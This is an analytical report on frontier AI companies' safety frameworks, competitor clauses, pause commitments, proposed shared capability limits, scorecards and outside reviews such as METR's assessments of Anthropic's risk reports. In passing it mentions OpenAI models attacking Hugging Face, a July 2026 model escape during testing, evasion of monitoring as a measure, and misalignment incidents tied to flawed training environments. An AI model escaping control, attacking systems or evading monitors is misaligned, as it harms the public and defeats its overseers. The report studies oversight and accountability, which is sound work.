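Now suppose that a catastrophe would cost $1 trillion and that a year's pause costs each developer $5 billion. A developer that pauses alone prevents only $2 billion of expected harm, so even one that cared about society's losses as much as its own would keep developing. If all five pause, they lose $25 billion in total and prevent $49 billion of expected harm. A developer that cared about society's losses would then have good reason to keep to the joint pause, because resuming alone would save it $5 billion but create $41 billion of expected harm. A developer that counted only its own costs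 would resume, so a joint pause that includes one needs enforcement.

The example works because attackers can switch models, so it fits misuse much better than misalignment. If a developer stops running a model that might escape its control, no rival's model escapes in its place, and most of that developer's 1 per cent risk disappears. A company that cites its competitors to justify running a possibly misaligned model therefore needs a different argument, for example that a less careful rival would take the lead.

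### OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta

OpenAI included an adjustment clause in its framework of April 2025. It applies if another developer releases a model with High or Critical ability without comparable safeguards. OpenAI reasons that such a release could raise the risk to the world and limit how much its own safeguards can achieve. It may then change the safeguards it requires for that type of ability, but only if it

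- rigorously confirms that the rival has released such a model;
- judges that the change does not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm;
- publicly acknowledges the change;
- keeps its safeguards more protective than the rival's, and shares information to support this claim.

The public acknowledgement is valuable because outsiders would know when OpenAI had used the clause. The promise to remain more protective than the rival is weaker than it sounds, because the least careful developer sets the standard. If a rival's safeguards stopped 30 per cent of attackers, OpenAI could weaken its own from stopping 95 per cent to stopping 40 per cent and still be more protective. The condition on overall risk should prevent so large a cut, but it is also a test of marginal risk, and each of the five developers in the example could argue that its own cut barely changed the total risk.

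Confirming a rival's conduct is also difficult, because OpenAI would have to know both what the rival's model can do and how well its developer protects it. Independent tests such as FAR.AI's can help assess the protections, but OpenAI would still have to establish that a poorly protected model had reached OpenAI's High capability level.

Competitors can affect OpenAI's decisions even when OpenAI does not invoke the clause. When its Safety Advisory Group judges whether a model's safeguards are sufficient, it considers the "baseline risk from other deployments", including public evidence of other developers' safeguards. The four conditions do not apply to this judgement, so the group could accept weaker safeguards because similar models are already on the market, and OpenAI would not have to announce an adjustment. OpenAI does promise to publish its reasoning for major deployments, which might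 reveal how much the comparison mattered.

Google DeepMind and Meta take account of rivals in other ways. DeepMind can accept weaker security if others protect similar models no better, on the reasoning that strong security achieves little when a thief can steal an equivalent model elsewhere. DeepMind would then match its competitors' security, whereas OpenAI promises to stay more protective than the rival it cites.

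Meta compares its models with competitors' earlier, when deciding whether a model crosses the critical threshold. A critical model must "uniquely enable" a catastrophic scenario, so if a rival's model already enables the same scenario, Meta's may never cross the threshold. Meta would then have no safeguards to relax and no reduction to acknowledge. OpenAI's clause is easier to monitor because it starts from a stated requirement and commits OpenAI to disclosing any reduction publicly.

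### Anthropic's three scenarios

Anthropic's policy had an escape clause from the start, which Williams and Freund say broadened over time. In 2023, the company could loosen its restrictions only in an "extreme emergency", such as a clearly bad actor developing AI so recklessly that a global catastrophe was imminent. The second version of the policy let the company lower its safeguards if another developer had passed, or was about to pass, one of Anthropic's thresholds without equivalent protection. Anthropic would then also put significant effort into persuading the US government to act.

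Until February 2026, Anthropic started from strong requirements and could lower them if its competitors did not match them. It now starts from weaker requirements and raises them if its competitors do the same or if it has a clear lead. The change matters most when Anthropic does not know what its competitors are doing, because the weaker requirements now apply by default.

The current policy has three commitments related to competitors. Two concern "highly capable" models, those that cross Anthropic's threshold for automated AI research.

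| Scenario | What Anthropic has to know | What it promises |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic is in the lead | It has, or will imminently have, a highly capable model, and clear evidence shows that no competitor will soon have one | To require a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, and to delay development and deployment as needed while it believes it has a significant lead |
| Competitors have strong safety measures | Strong evidence shows that every competitor with such a model, or about to have one, can make a strong argument of this kind | To match or exceed those competitors' overall risk reduction, and to delay until it can |
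| A rival has a better safeguard | Strong evidence shows that the safeguard is a significant improvement on Anthropic's own and that Anthropic could match it at similar or lower cost | To make a significant effort to match it, but not necessarily to delay |

The promise for a company in the lead follows from how marginal risk is calculated. A developer far ahead of the others is like the last of the five in the example, because attackers have no equally capable model to switch to. But any delay shrinks the lead, and once its rivals catch up, Anthropic may proceed even if it has not shown that the risk is contained.

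None of the three commitments requires a delay in a close race with at least one careless competitor. In such a race, Anthropic has no clear lead, and a single competitor without a strong safety argument releases it from the promise to match the others. This is probably the most dangerous of the likely situations, and it may not be far away. Anthropic said in November that it had met its research threshold on the basis of expected models, and OpenAI has rated GPT-6.2 Astra High for self-improvement. Anthropic would find it hard to get clear evidence that no competitor was close behind.

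The commitment to adopt better safeguards is modest but useful, because it can apply long before any model automates research. Williams and Freund welcome it as support for a "race to the top" and hope other companies will copy it. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, describes one way such a race works. When new employees tell him they chose Anthropic for a particular responsible practice, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down. He reports that those companies almost always become much more interested in the practice. This is a chief executive's account of his own company's influence, but it is plausible that competition for staff can strengthen safeguards even while competition for customers weakens them.

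### When marginal risk carries the decision

Anthropic's risk report must meet extra requirements if the company concludes that AI systems like its own are imposing a high risk across the industry, and if it relies partly on marginal risk to justify going ahead. The report must compare Anthropic's models and safeguards with those of relevant competitors and explain how the comparison affected the company's assessment. It must also set out any benefits of continuing, and what Anthropic has done to warn the public and encourage regulation.

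If the argument plays "a major role" in the decision, both the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust must also approve the report, but the policy does not specify who decides whether the role was major.

Anthropic also promises to acknowledge when its models pose a significant absolute risk, even if they add little to the industry's total. This addresses the main fault in the five-developer example, where a test of marginal risk leaves out most of the danger. Readers would at least learn about the 1 per cent risk as well as the 0.2 per cent.

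Anthropic describes marginal risk analysis as taking into account the risks "unavoidably posed by other AI systems". Calling those risks unavoidable is a more questionable assumption. Each of the five developers could say the same of the risks from the other four, although each could avoid its own share by stopping. A company that relies on this argument should have to explain why its rivals would not stop if it did, and say whether it has asked them.

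### The case for dropping the promise to pause

Holden Karnofsky, the Anthropic employee who led the rewrite, defended it in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* (Karnofsky, 2026), a post published the day the company released the new policy. Giving his own views and not the company's, he argues that a promise to pause unilaterally was never a good idea.

Karnofsky's practical argument concerns security. Anthropic's leaders saw a reasonable chance that the company's models would cross the next thresholds within two years. People generally understood the old policy to require protection against state-backed thieves at that point. Karnofsky saw no plausible way to have that protection ready in time without pausing, potentially for years, or restricting the company's work so much that the effect would be similar.

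He expects that some companies not far behind would see such a pause as an opportunity, and that it would energise them and probably help them raise money and recruit. Anthropic might also lose political influence, because the leader in a race is often the most credible party to propose a draw.

A pause that harmed the company might still be worthwhile if it persuaded governments to restrain everyone. Karnofsky doubts that it would, because the company may be in what he calls the "grey zone", where it can neither show that the risk is low nor convince others that it is high. His example is Anthropic's precautionary use of ASL-3 safeguards from May 2025. More than nine months later, despite considerable work, including a large randomised trial, the company still had no compelling evidence that the risk was high. He thinks a company that paused in the grey zone would seem to be raising a false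 alarm.

Karnofsky can imagine circumstances that would justify a unilateral pause, but they depend on the politics of the moment and on what evidence would convince which people, and he has very little confidence that anyone could define them in advance. He also expects little from the new commitments related to competitors. He describes them as an attempt to signal intentions, not to solve a coordination problem, partly because Anthropic has little information about its rivals' safeguards and unreleased models.

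Karnofsky's argument about security is hard to rebut, since a company cannot keep a promise it has no means to fulfill. His political argument has become less convincing. A pause that would have looked alarmist in February was easier to defend after OpenAI's models attacked Hugging Face in July, and by the autumn Amodei was publicly arguing that the industry needed to slow down. OpenAI also showed that a leading company could stop some of its most important work without waiting for its rivals. But its pauses lasted weeks, while Karnofsky was writing about a pause that might last years.

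### The case against a promise that yields to competition

Competition is one of the main reasons a company might weaken its safeguards. A company with no close rival loses little by delaying a model and hardly needs a promise to do so. When a rival is about to overtake it, the company has more to lose from a delay, and a promise is useful because it rules out the tempting choice in advance. If a clause releases the company from its promise in that situation, the promise binds it mainly when it would have done what it promised anyway.

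Such clauses can also reinforce each other. If one developer relaxes its safeguards because a second is careless, a third can cite both as grounds for relaxing its own. Each may sincerely believe it is only responding to the others. The company that wants to proceed also decides whether its competitors' conduct has released it from its promise. It usually has poor information about them and a strong incentive to judge them harshly.

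Williams and Freund add that an actual pause would have credibly signaled that Anthropic considered the danger serious, and might have prompted governments or other companies to deal with the collective problem. They do not expect the same reaction to a risk report that calls the risk unacceptably high and then defends a release. They also argue that if the problem is collective, Anthropic should by its own logic push harder for regulation. Amodei has since pushed harder, and his November essay outlines possible legislation.

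Anthropic also lost some trust over the change. One commenter on Karnofsky's post recalls employees saying more than a dozen times that the policy tied the company to the mast, like Odysseus passing the Sirens. The commenter regards the rewrite as a meaningful breach of that promise, but acknowledges that the text always allowed revisions. The commenter had also long predicted that Anthropic would weaken its requirement for protection against state hackers before having to meet it. The commenter and Karnofsky agree that this goal was out of reach, and Anthropic would have lost less trust if it had admitted this earlier.

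Karnofsky is right that an open-ended promise to pause alone was not credible, but Anthropic had alternatives to both that promise and the present gap. It could have committed to pause for a fixed period, such as three months, whatever its rivals did, which would have limited the disadvantage. It could also have promised to join any pause that its main competitors accepted and outsiders could verify, which would have required nothing of it unless those competitors agreed. Karnofsky writes that he would not want Anthropic to go ahead with high-risk systems if an industry-wide pause looked possible, but none of the three scenarios commits Anthropic to holding back in that case.

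### Proposals for common limits

In autumn 2026, the leaders of both companies began to propose limits that developers would adopt together. In the first part of his essay, Amodei called on democratic governments and industry to jointly govern the pace of AI. Kanchwala reports in *'We Are Unapologetically On Team Humanity'* that Altman responded in September by supporting shared standards and independent auditors, but said that pacing did not mean stopping innovation.

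Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, made a more specific proposal in November. *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but* (Davidmanheim, 2026) quotes its main passage. Developers would agree on a first limit and commit not to cross it until they reached a concrete milestone in understanding and monitoring AI. This milestone could be, for example, a successor to the monitors that read a model's written reasoning. Further limits would follow.

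Altman and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, took up the idea on 30 November in OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*. They proposed that there should be "evolving limits" on how smart superintelligence (AI far more capable than people) becomes relative to people, and that developers should have to demonstrate sufficient safeguards before they pass each capability threshold. Downes (2026) quotes both principles in a short commentary of the same title.

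The proposal responds to the problem of pausing alone. OpenAI argues that developers need shared rules so that cautious companies do not fall behind, and says that its own pause in September came "at a real competitive cost". But *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (Constantin, 2026) points out that Altman and Brockman do not say where the first limit should be, who would check compliance or what would happen to a company that crossed it. The plan does tie progress to a milestone in monitoring, so Downes is too dismissive in calling it a fancy way of saying that there are no limits. However, it cannot restrain anyone until developers agree on a numerical limit.

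### What the limit would measure

OpenAI wants to base the number partly on perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text. A language model assigns a probability to each possible next token, usually a word or part of a word. Its loss, or log-perplexity, is the average of −log *p*, where *p* is the probability it gave to the token that came next, so a lower loss means better prediction. Pachocki expects further transformative abilities to appear at a log-perplexity of about 0.68 to 0.7. If he is using natural logarithms, a model in that range typically gives the correct token a probability of about 50 per cent. That probability varies by only about one percentage point across the range, so developers would have to measure loss precisely and in the same way.

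Developers do not currently measure loss in a comparable way. Davidmanheim notes that Anthropic's models split text into many more tokens per word than OpenAI's, which lowers their loss per token. Suppose two equally good models each have a total loss of 1.4 on a long word. If the first splits the word into two tokens and the second splits it into four, their losses per token are 0.7 and 0.35. Comparing these figures would make the second model look much closer to the limit. Developers could largely solve this by measuring loss per character on the same text.

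On 4 December, Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, raised deeper problems in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026). He published Anthropic's own loss figures, offered to work on shared measures and called loss an excellent research tool. Loss can, for example, forecast how strong a model will be after pretraining, the stage in which it learns from large amounts of text. But it does not measure what the model learns afterwards through reinforcement learning.

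The gap can be large, according to the figures in 凤凰网's *Anthropic回应AI限速设想* (2026), a Chinese news report on Kaplan's reply. The scores come from Anthropic's internal index of overall ability.

| OpenAI models compared | Pretraining loss | Ability scores |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o and o1 | Almost the same | 127 and 142.5 |
| GPT-4.5 and o3 | Lower for GPT-4.5 | 137 and 149 |

A limit based on loss would have stopped GPT-4.5 before o3, although o3 was the more capable model. Kaplan also thinks developers could easily cheat by changing the training in ways that worsen the loss without weakening the model. A limit on loss alone might lead even honest developers to put more effort into reinforcement learning, where he sees a greater risk of misalignment. Anthropic has evidence that flaws in some of its thousands of reinforcement learning environments contributed to recent incidents.

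Kaplan would keep loss as one measure and add three others: a model's overall ability after all its training, its ability to evade monitoring, and how much AI is speeding up AI research. These are closer to the dangers a limit is meant to control, but they are harder to measure and compare. Developers can calculate loss from a fixed text, whereas the result of an evasion test depends on who designs the monitor and whether the model performs as well as it can. A combination seems better than any single number, provided outsiders run the less objective tests.

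Shared measures would also supply some of the information the companies need to apply their current clauses. OpenAI could more easily confirm that a rival had reached a dangerous level, and Anthropic would have better evidence about whether it was in the lead. But if a rival refused to join a voluntary common limit or crossed it, each company would still have to choose whether to hold back while the rival went ahead. Amodei proposes putting speed limits into law and seeking coordination with China as well.

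## Scoring the frameworks and the record of kept promises

A company's promise to hold back, whether alone or together with its rivals, is worth little unless outsiders can check it. Public documents show whether a company published a framework, what it promised, how the wording changed, and whether a new model came with the safety documents the company had promised. They don't show how well the company guards its model weights or whether staff stopped a test when they should have. Several groups have used the public record to produce scores, some for the wording of the promises and some for evidence that companies kept them.

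### Twelve frameworks against 65 criteria

*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025), from SaferAI, is the most detailed grading of what the frameworks say. It assesses the twelve frameworks that Seoul signatories had published. Its 65 criteria come from SaferAI's risk management scheme, which adapts practices from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The criteria fall into four equally weighted groups: identifying risks, analysing them, treating them, and governance, which covers who decides and who checks.

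The team scored each framework on each criterion from 0 per cent, if it did not mention the practice, to 100 per cent. Wording such as "we may consider" scored lower than "we will". The team read only the frameworks, not system cards or research papers, and published its reasons for all 780 scores.

| Company | Overall | Risk treatment | Risk governance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 34% | 41% | 49% |
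| OpenAI | 33% | 38% | 35% |
| G42 | 24% | 24% | 38% |
| Meta | 21% | 20% | 15% |
| Google DeepMind | 20% | 27% | 12% |
| Microsoft | 18% | 28% | 25% |
| Amazon | 18% | 23% | 21% |
| xAI | 16% | 5% | 16% |
| Nvidia | 16% | 14% | 23% |
| Magic | 11% | 8% | 10% |
| Naver | 10% | 8% | 18% |
| Cohere | 8% | 12% | 7% |
| Best clause on each criterion combined | 54% | 54% | 75% |

The scores are low partly because the standard is high. Stelling and colleagues call it aspirational, since nuclear operators had decades to develop such practices. But a company that copied the best of the twelve companies' clauses on each criterion would score 54 per cent, three times the median of 18. The gap is widest in governance, where an AI company could imitate the risk officers, auditors and board committees that banks and power stations have long had. In risk analysis, where the methods may not exist yet, even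 the best clauses combined score only 39 per cent.

An executive risk officer is a senior manager who oversees risk, ideally with enough independence to challenge commercial decisions. Eight of the twelve frameworks score zero on having one. Anthropic scores 75 per cent for its Responsible Scaling Officer, although its policy doesn't make clear whether the officer makes the risky decisions or challenges other people's. Seven frameworks, including those of OpenAI, Meta and Amazon, score zero on internal audit, and Microsoft scores highest, at 50 per cent. G42 commits to yearly external audits. Anthropic commits to outside reviews about once a year, but these only check whether it followed its procedures. No company promises to let outside evaluators write up their findings without interference.

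The frameworks do better on the rules for approving a model, where ten of the twelve score at least 50 per cent. Most companies have therefore written down who decides, but few have appointed anyone to check the decision.

### A clause that can be broken

Stelling and colleagues conclude that the frameworks are better at helping companies learn than at helping outsiders hold them accountable. The frameworks often qualify the most important actions, including a pause, with phrases such as "as appropriate", so an outsider can't predict what the company will do or show afterwards that it did the wrong thing.

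Two companies loosened their wording while the study was under way. In February 2025, xAI committed to notifying law enforcement immediately in certain cases, but by August it wrote only that it "may notify" them. Google DeepMind wrote in its February 2025 framework that a safety case "will be updated through red-teaming and revisions to our threat models". In September, it changed this to "may be updated if deemed necessary by post-market monitoring", and the April 2026 version still has "may".

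DeepMind could hardly break the September sentence. If a stranger published a working jailbreak and the safety case stayed the same for a year, the company could answer that nobody had deemed an update necessary. The February sentence is firmer, but it has no deadline, so the company could always be about to comply. A version that outsiders could check might read as follows, with an invented job title and invented figures:

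> If anyone shows us a method that makes a model at a critical capability level answer 5 or more of 50 fixed weapons questions, the head of frontier safety will revise the model's safety case within 14 days and publish the conclusion. If the revision is late, we will limit the model to vetted users until we publish the conclusion.

| Part of the promise | February 2025 | September 2025 | Rewritten |
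|---|---|---|---|
| Trigger | Red-teaming and new threat models | The company thinks an update necessary | Somebody demonstrates a jailbreak |
| Measure | None | None | 5 of 50 fixed questions |
| Date | None | None | 14 days |
| Responsible person | None | None | Head of frontier safety |

The person who reported the jailbreak would know when the 14 days began and could check the result without access to the company's files. With this measure, the company couldn't dismiss the report as trivial, and critics couldn't treat one odd answer as a failure. The company could still choose its new safeguards, so the clause wouldn't bring back the fixed lists that Anthropic found went out of date.

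Such a clause has drawbacks. Five questions is an arbitrary threshold, and a hurried revision might be a poor one. The company could also train the model to refuse those 50 questions and little else, so an outside tester should hold them. A specific promise is also easier to enforce, which adds to the company's legal risk. Still, two weeks and a named official are reasonable to ask for when a model could help someone make a weapon.

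### Risk tolerance and treatment in the latest index

Anthropic's score of 34 per cent is for a policy it has since replaced. The *AI Safety Index* (2026), published in July by the nonprofit Future of Life Institute, covers the newer policy. Seven outside experts graded nine companies on 37 indicators in six areas, including safety frameworks. They graded each area as a whole, so risk tolerance and risk treatment have no separate grades, but the evidence sheets allow a comparison of the five companies that have a framework.

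| Company and grade for its framework | Harm it wants to prevent | Link between thresholds and safeguards |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, B− | More than 50 deaths in one incident or $1 billion in damage; its Responsible Scaling Policy covers much worse events | Each described ability requires a safety argument |
| OpenAI, C+ | Thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage | Each threshold has its own safeguards, but no clear link to particular tests |
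| Google DeepMind, C | "Severe" and "significant but not severe" harm, with no detailed definition of either | Each critical threshold has a recommended security level; staff tailor the deployment safeguards |
| Meta, C− | Eight listed outcomes | Test scores trigger further checks for hacking; Meta discloses none for chemical and biological weapons |
| xAI, D | More than 100 deaths or over $1 billion in damage from certain attacks | Some numerical thresholds, but no particular safeguards attached to them |

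A risk tolerance covers both how severe a harm is and how likely it may be before it becomes unacceptable. Three companies in the second column put a figure on the harm, but none states the acceptable likelihood. xAI comes closest, with a "non-trivial" risk. The harm figures also differ widely. An attack that killed 500 people would count under xAI's framework and under the compliance document Anthropic wrote for California and EU law, but would fall below the death toll in OpenAI's Preparedness Framework.

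A rule for proportionate mitigation needs both a measurable threshold and the safeguards that follow when a model exceeds it. xAI got a low grade on risk treatment even though it provides more numbers than some of its better-graded rivals. It sets numerical limits for biological and chemical risks and for loss of control, but doesn't specify which safeguards follow if a model exceeds them. One reviewer called the thresholds "effectively non-binding". OpenAI does link safeguards to thresholds, but outsiders can't tie those thresholds to a test score.

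The reviewers were harshest about promises to pause. They found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or abandoned them. One reviewer wrote that Anthropic's retreat had "undermined safety frameworks across the board". According to Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026), the index suggests that the voluntary system began to erode before governments had a durable alternative.

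Both assessments put Anthropic and OpenAI first, but their agreement is weaker confirmation than it would be if they were independent. The Future of Life Institute used SaferAI's indicators for this area and drew on its evidence, though its own panel gave the grades.

### Who published a framework

The simplest test of the Seoul signatories' conduct is whether they published a framework by the Paris summit of February 2025. In September 2024, *A Grading Rubric for AI Safety Frameworks* (2024), by Alaga, Schuett and Anderljung, counted only four companies with a framework. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* counted twelve in March 2025, so the deadline seems to have prompted many of the others to publish.

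| Record | Signatories |
|---|---|
| Published before the summit or at it | Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Magic, Meta, Microsoft, Amazon, G42, xAI (a draft) |
| Published by March 2025 at the latest | Naver, Cohere, Nvidia |
| Published documents that cover part of the promise | IBM, Samsung Electronics |
| Published no framework | 01.ai, Inflection AI, MiniMax, Mistral AI, Technology Innovation Institute, Zhipu |

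Naver, Cohere and Nvidia may have missed the deadline, but only by weeks. After that, progress stopped. METR's December 2025 edition lists the same twelve companies, and its online list, *Frontier AI Safety Policies*, puts IBM and Samsung in a separate group. The Future of Life Institute, which collected evidence until June 2026, found that Mistral and Zhipu, now called Z.ai, had still published no framework. Z.ai answered the institute's survey, and reviewers criticised it for leaving the matter to government guidance. Mistral did not answer. It may have submitted a framework to regulators under the EU's code of practice, which it has signed, but that would not fulfil its promise at Seoul to publish one.

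Twelve out of twenty is a fair result for a promise without penalties, but the count treats a thin framework the same as a thorough one. The Midas Project (2025), a watchdog group, applied a stricter test a week after the summit and found that most of the original sixteen signatories had failed to keep some part of the promise. Meta and xAI were among them, although both had published something.

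### The White House promises of 2023

The White House commitments covered far more than publishing a framework. In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) turned them into 30 yes-or-no questions, such as whether a company has a programme to detect insider threats. They scored the fifteen signatories of 2023 and Apple, which signed in July 2024. Two of the researchers independently answered every question for each company, using only what the companies had published by the end of 2024. They agreed on about three quarters of the 480 answers, and the whole team settled the rest.

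The average score was 53 per cent. OpenAI satisfied 25 of the 30 questions, while Apple satisfied four. The seven companies that signed first averaged 69 per cent, and the eight that joined two months later averaged 45. Companies scored worst on protecting model weights, where the average was 17 per cent and eleven companies scored zero.

The scores do not show that companies broke 47 per cent of their promises. Only one of the eight commitments was a promise to report publicly, so a company could protect its model weights well without disclosing how, for good reason, and still score zero for it. Some signatories barely develop models and have few weights to protect.

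Other scores are too generous. Half of the companies received full marks for watermarking sound and images although they made no models that produce either. Without those automatic points, the average would be roughly 50 per cent. Meta earned a point for protecting children because it partners with two child-safety organisations, although encryption on its platforms prevents detection of child sexual exploitation. Wang and colleagues gave credit for any constructive step because companies commit only "generally" to such aims under the White House text.

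Public reporting is the exception, because a company that promised to report and stays silent has broken its promise. All sixteen companies reported their models' capabilities, which also helps market the models. But OpenAI, which had the highest overall score, missed two of the seven reporting questions because the researchers did not find adequate reports on its leading model's limitations or suitable uses.

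Even a perfect score would not show that the commitments changed anything, since a company may already have been doing everything it promised. Wang and colleagues suggest that, six months after making a commitment, companies publish a report on what they did to meet it. The public would then at least know when to check.

### Documented lapses

xAI's release of Grok 4 in July 2025 is one of the clearer breaches. The company had committed in its framework to share evaluation results, but it released the model without a model card, the document in which developers normally report them. Grok 4 also did better on hacking tests than the thresholds in xAI's draft framework allowed for, and the final version, which came out in August, no longer contained those thresholds. Stelling and colleagues give no explanation from xAI for either step. In 2026 the company also failed to answer the Future of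 Life Institute's survey, for the first time since the index began.

OpenAI was late in completing outside testing of its model, which it told the institute "was only completed after some period of broad internal use". This may not have broken any promise, because the Seoul text requires outside evaluation only "as appropriate". But a model can do harm before its release, as the July 2026 escape during OpenAI's own tests showed.

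OpenAI was the only company to disclose how its outside tests related to internal use. It was criticised for its answer, while companies that didn't disclose this avoided that criticism. Scorers who want more disclosure should score a missing answer no higher than a bad one.

A company can also avoid breaking a promise by changing it first. Anthropic did this in March 2025 with its commitment to define tests in advance, but it recorded the change and gave its reasons, so readers could judge them. Stelling and colleagues found no such justification for the changes at xAI and Google DeepMind.

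### Good documents and poor practice

OpenAI came first in the White House study, second in SaferAI's and first for risk assessment in the July 2026 index. In the same months, according to The New York Times, its executives were setting aside employees' warnings about unmonitored tests. Scorers working from public documents could not have known that. The opposite error is also possible, because a company with careful staff but a short framework will score badly.

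SaferAI's method also can't detect a badly chosen safeguard. A company earns credit for defining a capability threshold even if it sets the threshold so high that a dangerous model would fall below it. It can earn credit for an outside audit even if the auditor doesn't understand the subject.

The ranking depends on the scorers' choices. Anthropic beats OpenAI by one point in SaferAI's study, but without the governance scores OpenAI would lead by 33 per cent to 29. Meta scores one point more than Google DeepMind in the same study, but AI Lab Watch, a scorecard that also covers research and model documentation, gives DeepMind 20 per cent and Meta 5. G42's third place deserves some caution because SaferAI helped write G42's framework, as the study discloses. The Future of Life Institute scores companies partly on whether they have endorsed a call to prohibit superintelligence, which is as much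 a political position as a safety practice.

Averages can also obscure whether a company's mitigation matches its risk. A company can make up for a missing rule on pausing with good marks for its whistleblowing policy, but that policy won't prevent theft of the model weights. The individual scores are more useful than the totals because they show a regulator or a rival company exactly which clause is missing, and often which of the other eleven companies has already written it.

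## Reviewers and auditors with inside access

Outsiders can find out what a company's public documents leave out only by reading its internal records and questioning its staff. In 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI began to allow this, and six US companies promised the White House that they would bring in external auditors.

An outsider with that access can check whether a company followed its own procedure and whether its claim about risk is right. A company might complete every step on time and still call a dangerous model safe because its tests were poor. It might also skip half the steps and release a model that is harmless anyway. An accountant could do much of the work on procedure from records, dates and interviews, but judging a claim about risk takes people who know how a model might hide an ability.

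### Anthropic's rules for each kind of review

About once a year, Anthropic commissions a third party to review whether the company kept the main procedural commitments in its policy. The review does not cover "substantive outcomes". The reviewer could establish, for example, that Anthropic published a risk report on time, disclosed each redaction and shared the full text with at least 200 employees, but would not assess whether the report was right to call a risk "low".

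In external review, specialists read a private version of a risk report and publish a commentary on it. Anthropic calls this an experiment because no well-established organisations or procedures exist for it. Anthropic must complete a full review only if the report covers a "highly capable" model, meaning one that has crossed the threshold for automated AI research, and the public version is so heavily redacted that readers could not meaningfully judge its conclusions. The chief executive, the Responsible Scaling Officer, the board or the Long-Term Benefit Trust can decide that the redactions are that heavy. The Trust can also ask for a review of any report, though the result may stay private.

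| | Yearly compliance review | External review of a risk report |
|---|---|---|
| Reviewer | A third party, with no stated criteria | Experts in testing for dangerous abilities, with reasons to be candid and no conflicts of interest; the Trust approves the choice |
| Access | Not specified | The whole report, apart from redactions Anthropic makes for legal reasons |
| Subject | Main procedural commitments | Evidence, reasoning, disagreements, ways to reduce risk, and the redactions |
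| Publication | Not promised | A public report, which Anthropic asks for within 30 days |
| Effect on decisions | Not specified | Not specified |

External review organisations, the people who do the reviews and their superiors may not have a financial interest in Anthropic. These people also may not be relatives, partners or housemates of anyone at the company. Reviewers must protect confidential information but may otherwise publish what they like, including complaints about Anthropic's conduct during the review.

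A critical review usually comes too late to influence the decision it examines, though it can influence the next one. Once the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer have approved the report, Anthropic sends it to the board and the Trust, and to reviewers within a week of doing so. Anthropic says it will try to have reviewers finish before the board and the Trust look at the report.

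The first condition has also become ambiguous. In November, Anthropic said it had met the research threshold because of models it expects to build, though it judged that Claude Mythos 5.2 fell short. The review rule applies to models that Anthropic concludes have crossed the threshold. The next risk report, due by February 2027, might therefore contain no "highly capable" model, even though the company has met the threshold. Anthropic has invited reviews that were not strictly required and may do so again, but on this reading it could decline.

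### Design choices for a compliance review

Homewood, Williams and colleagues (2025) examine the procedural kind of check in *Third-Party Compliance Reviews for Frontier AI Safety Frameworks*. They expect such reviews to make companies more likely to follow their frameworks and to give outsiders some assurance that companies are complying. They also note that a reviewer with access to secrets is a security risk, that reviews take money and time, and that a bad result can damage a company's reputation. They think practices from other industries can reduce these problems but not remove them.

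A company that wants a review has to decide who conducts it, what information they see, how they judge compliance, what the public learns, how the findings affect development and deployment, and when the review takes place. Homewood and colleagues suggest a minimalist, a more ambitious and a comprehensive option for each decision. Anthropic's policy calls for a yearly review but specifies little else about it, so the company could satisfy the wording with a short private memo or with months of work and a published report.

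How a reviewer judges compliance affects how useful the review is to the board. Suppose a framework requires staff to answer every urgent alert within 30 minutes, and they answered 96 out of 100 in time. On a pass-or-fail test, the company would fail, just as it would if staff had answered none in time. If the reviewer instead reports the rate and what happened in the four late cases, the board can act on the findings.

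Google DeepMind's clause on updating safety cases is worded too loosely for any reviewer to check compliance with it. A compliance review would also be more useful if the company had to publish the findings and correct serious failures before its next release.

### METR's reviews of Anthropic's risk reports

METR has done most of the published work on the harder question, whether a claim about risk is right. Its May 2026 review examined Anthropic's claim that Claude Opus 4.6 was very unlikely to cause a catastrophe by automating research. METR doubted Anthropic's staff survey and found that the company had counted a missing answer as a "no". It also objected that the argument overlooked AI that speeds up research considerably but can't yet automate it fully. METR published its original review together with an updated one that anticipated Anthropic's changes to the report. The review led to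 corrections, but only after Anthropic had released the model.

In October, METR reviewed Anthropic's rating of the risk of catastrophe from misaligned models in high-stakes settings as low. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) said their best guess was that the rating was right, mainly because the models' capabilities were limited and less because of safeguards and alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that its methods would reveal a higher risk. After seeing examples that Anthropic had withheld from the public version, they also thought its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

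METR and Anthropic thus reached the same rating for different reasons. For hidden, pervasive misalignment, Anthropic relied mainly on evidence that its models were not misaligned in that way. METR relied on the limits of the models' capabilities, a reason that weakens as models become more capable. If METR is right, "low" was a fair rating for the July models, but their successors will need better monitoring or better evidence about their aims to justify the same rating.

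For the October review, Jurkovic and colleagues worked only from the internal version of the report, and they describe their review as relatively lightweight. Anthropic could have vetoed the review or removed any passage, but did neither. Its comments led to minor changes but did not alter the conclusions. These terms gave Anthropic more control than it has under its policy for a full external review, which lets it protect confidential information but not suppress criticism. METR had agreed to the terms before Anthropic announced wider access.

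The report assessed Anthropic's models as of 15 July, and the review appeared more than three months later. A delay of that length matters because the company may be using a stronger model by the time the review is published.

### The November assessment and its missing evidence

METR had much more inside access for its next study, *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), which assesses how much AI is speeding up the company's research. According to *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026), a small team spent eleven weeks on the study, interviewed roughly 15 employees and examined data on staffing, training compute and the performance of released and unreleased models.

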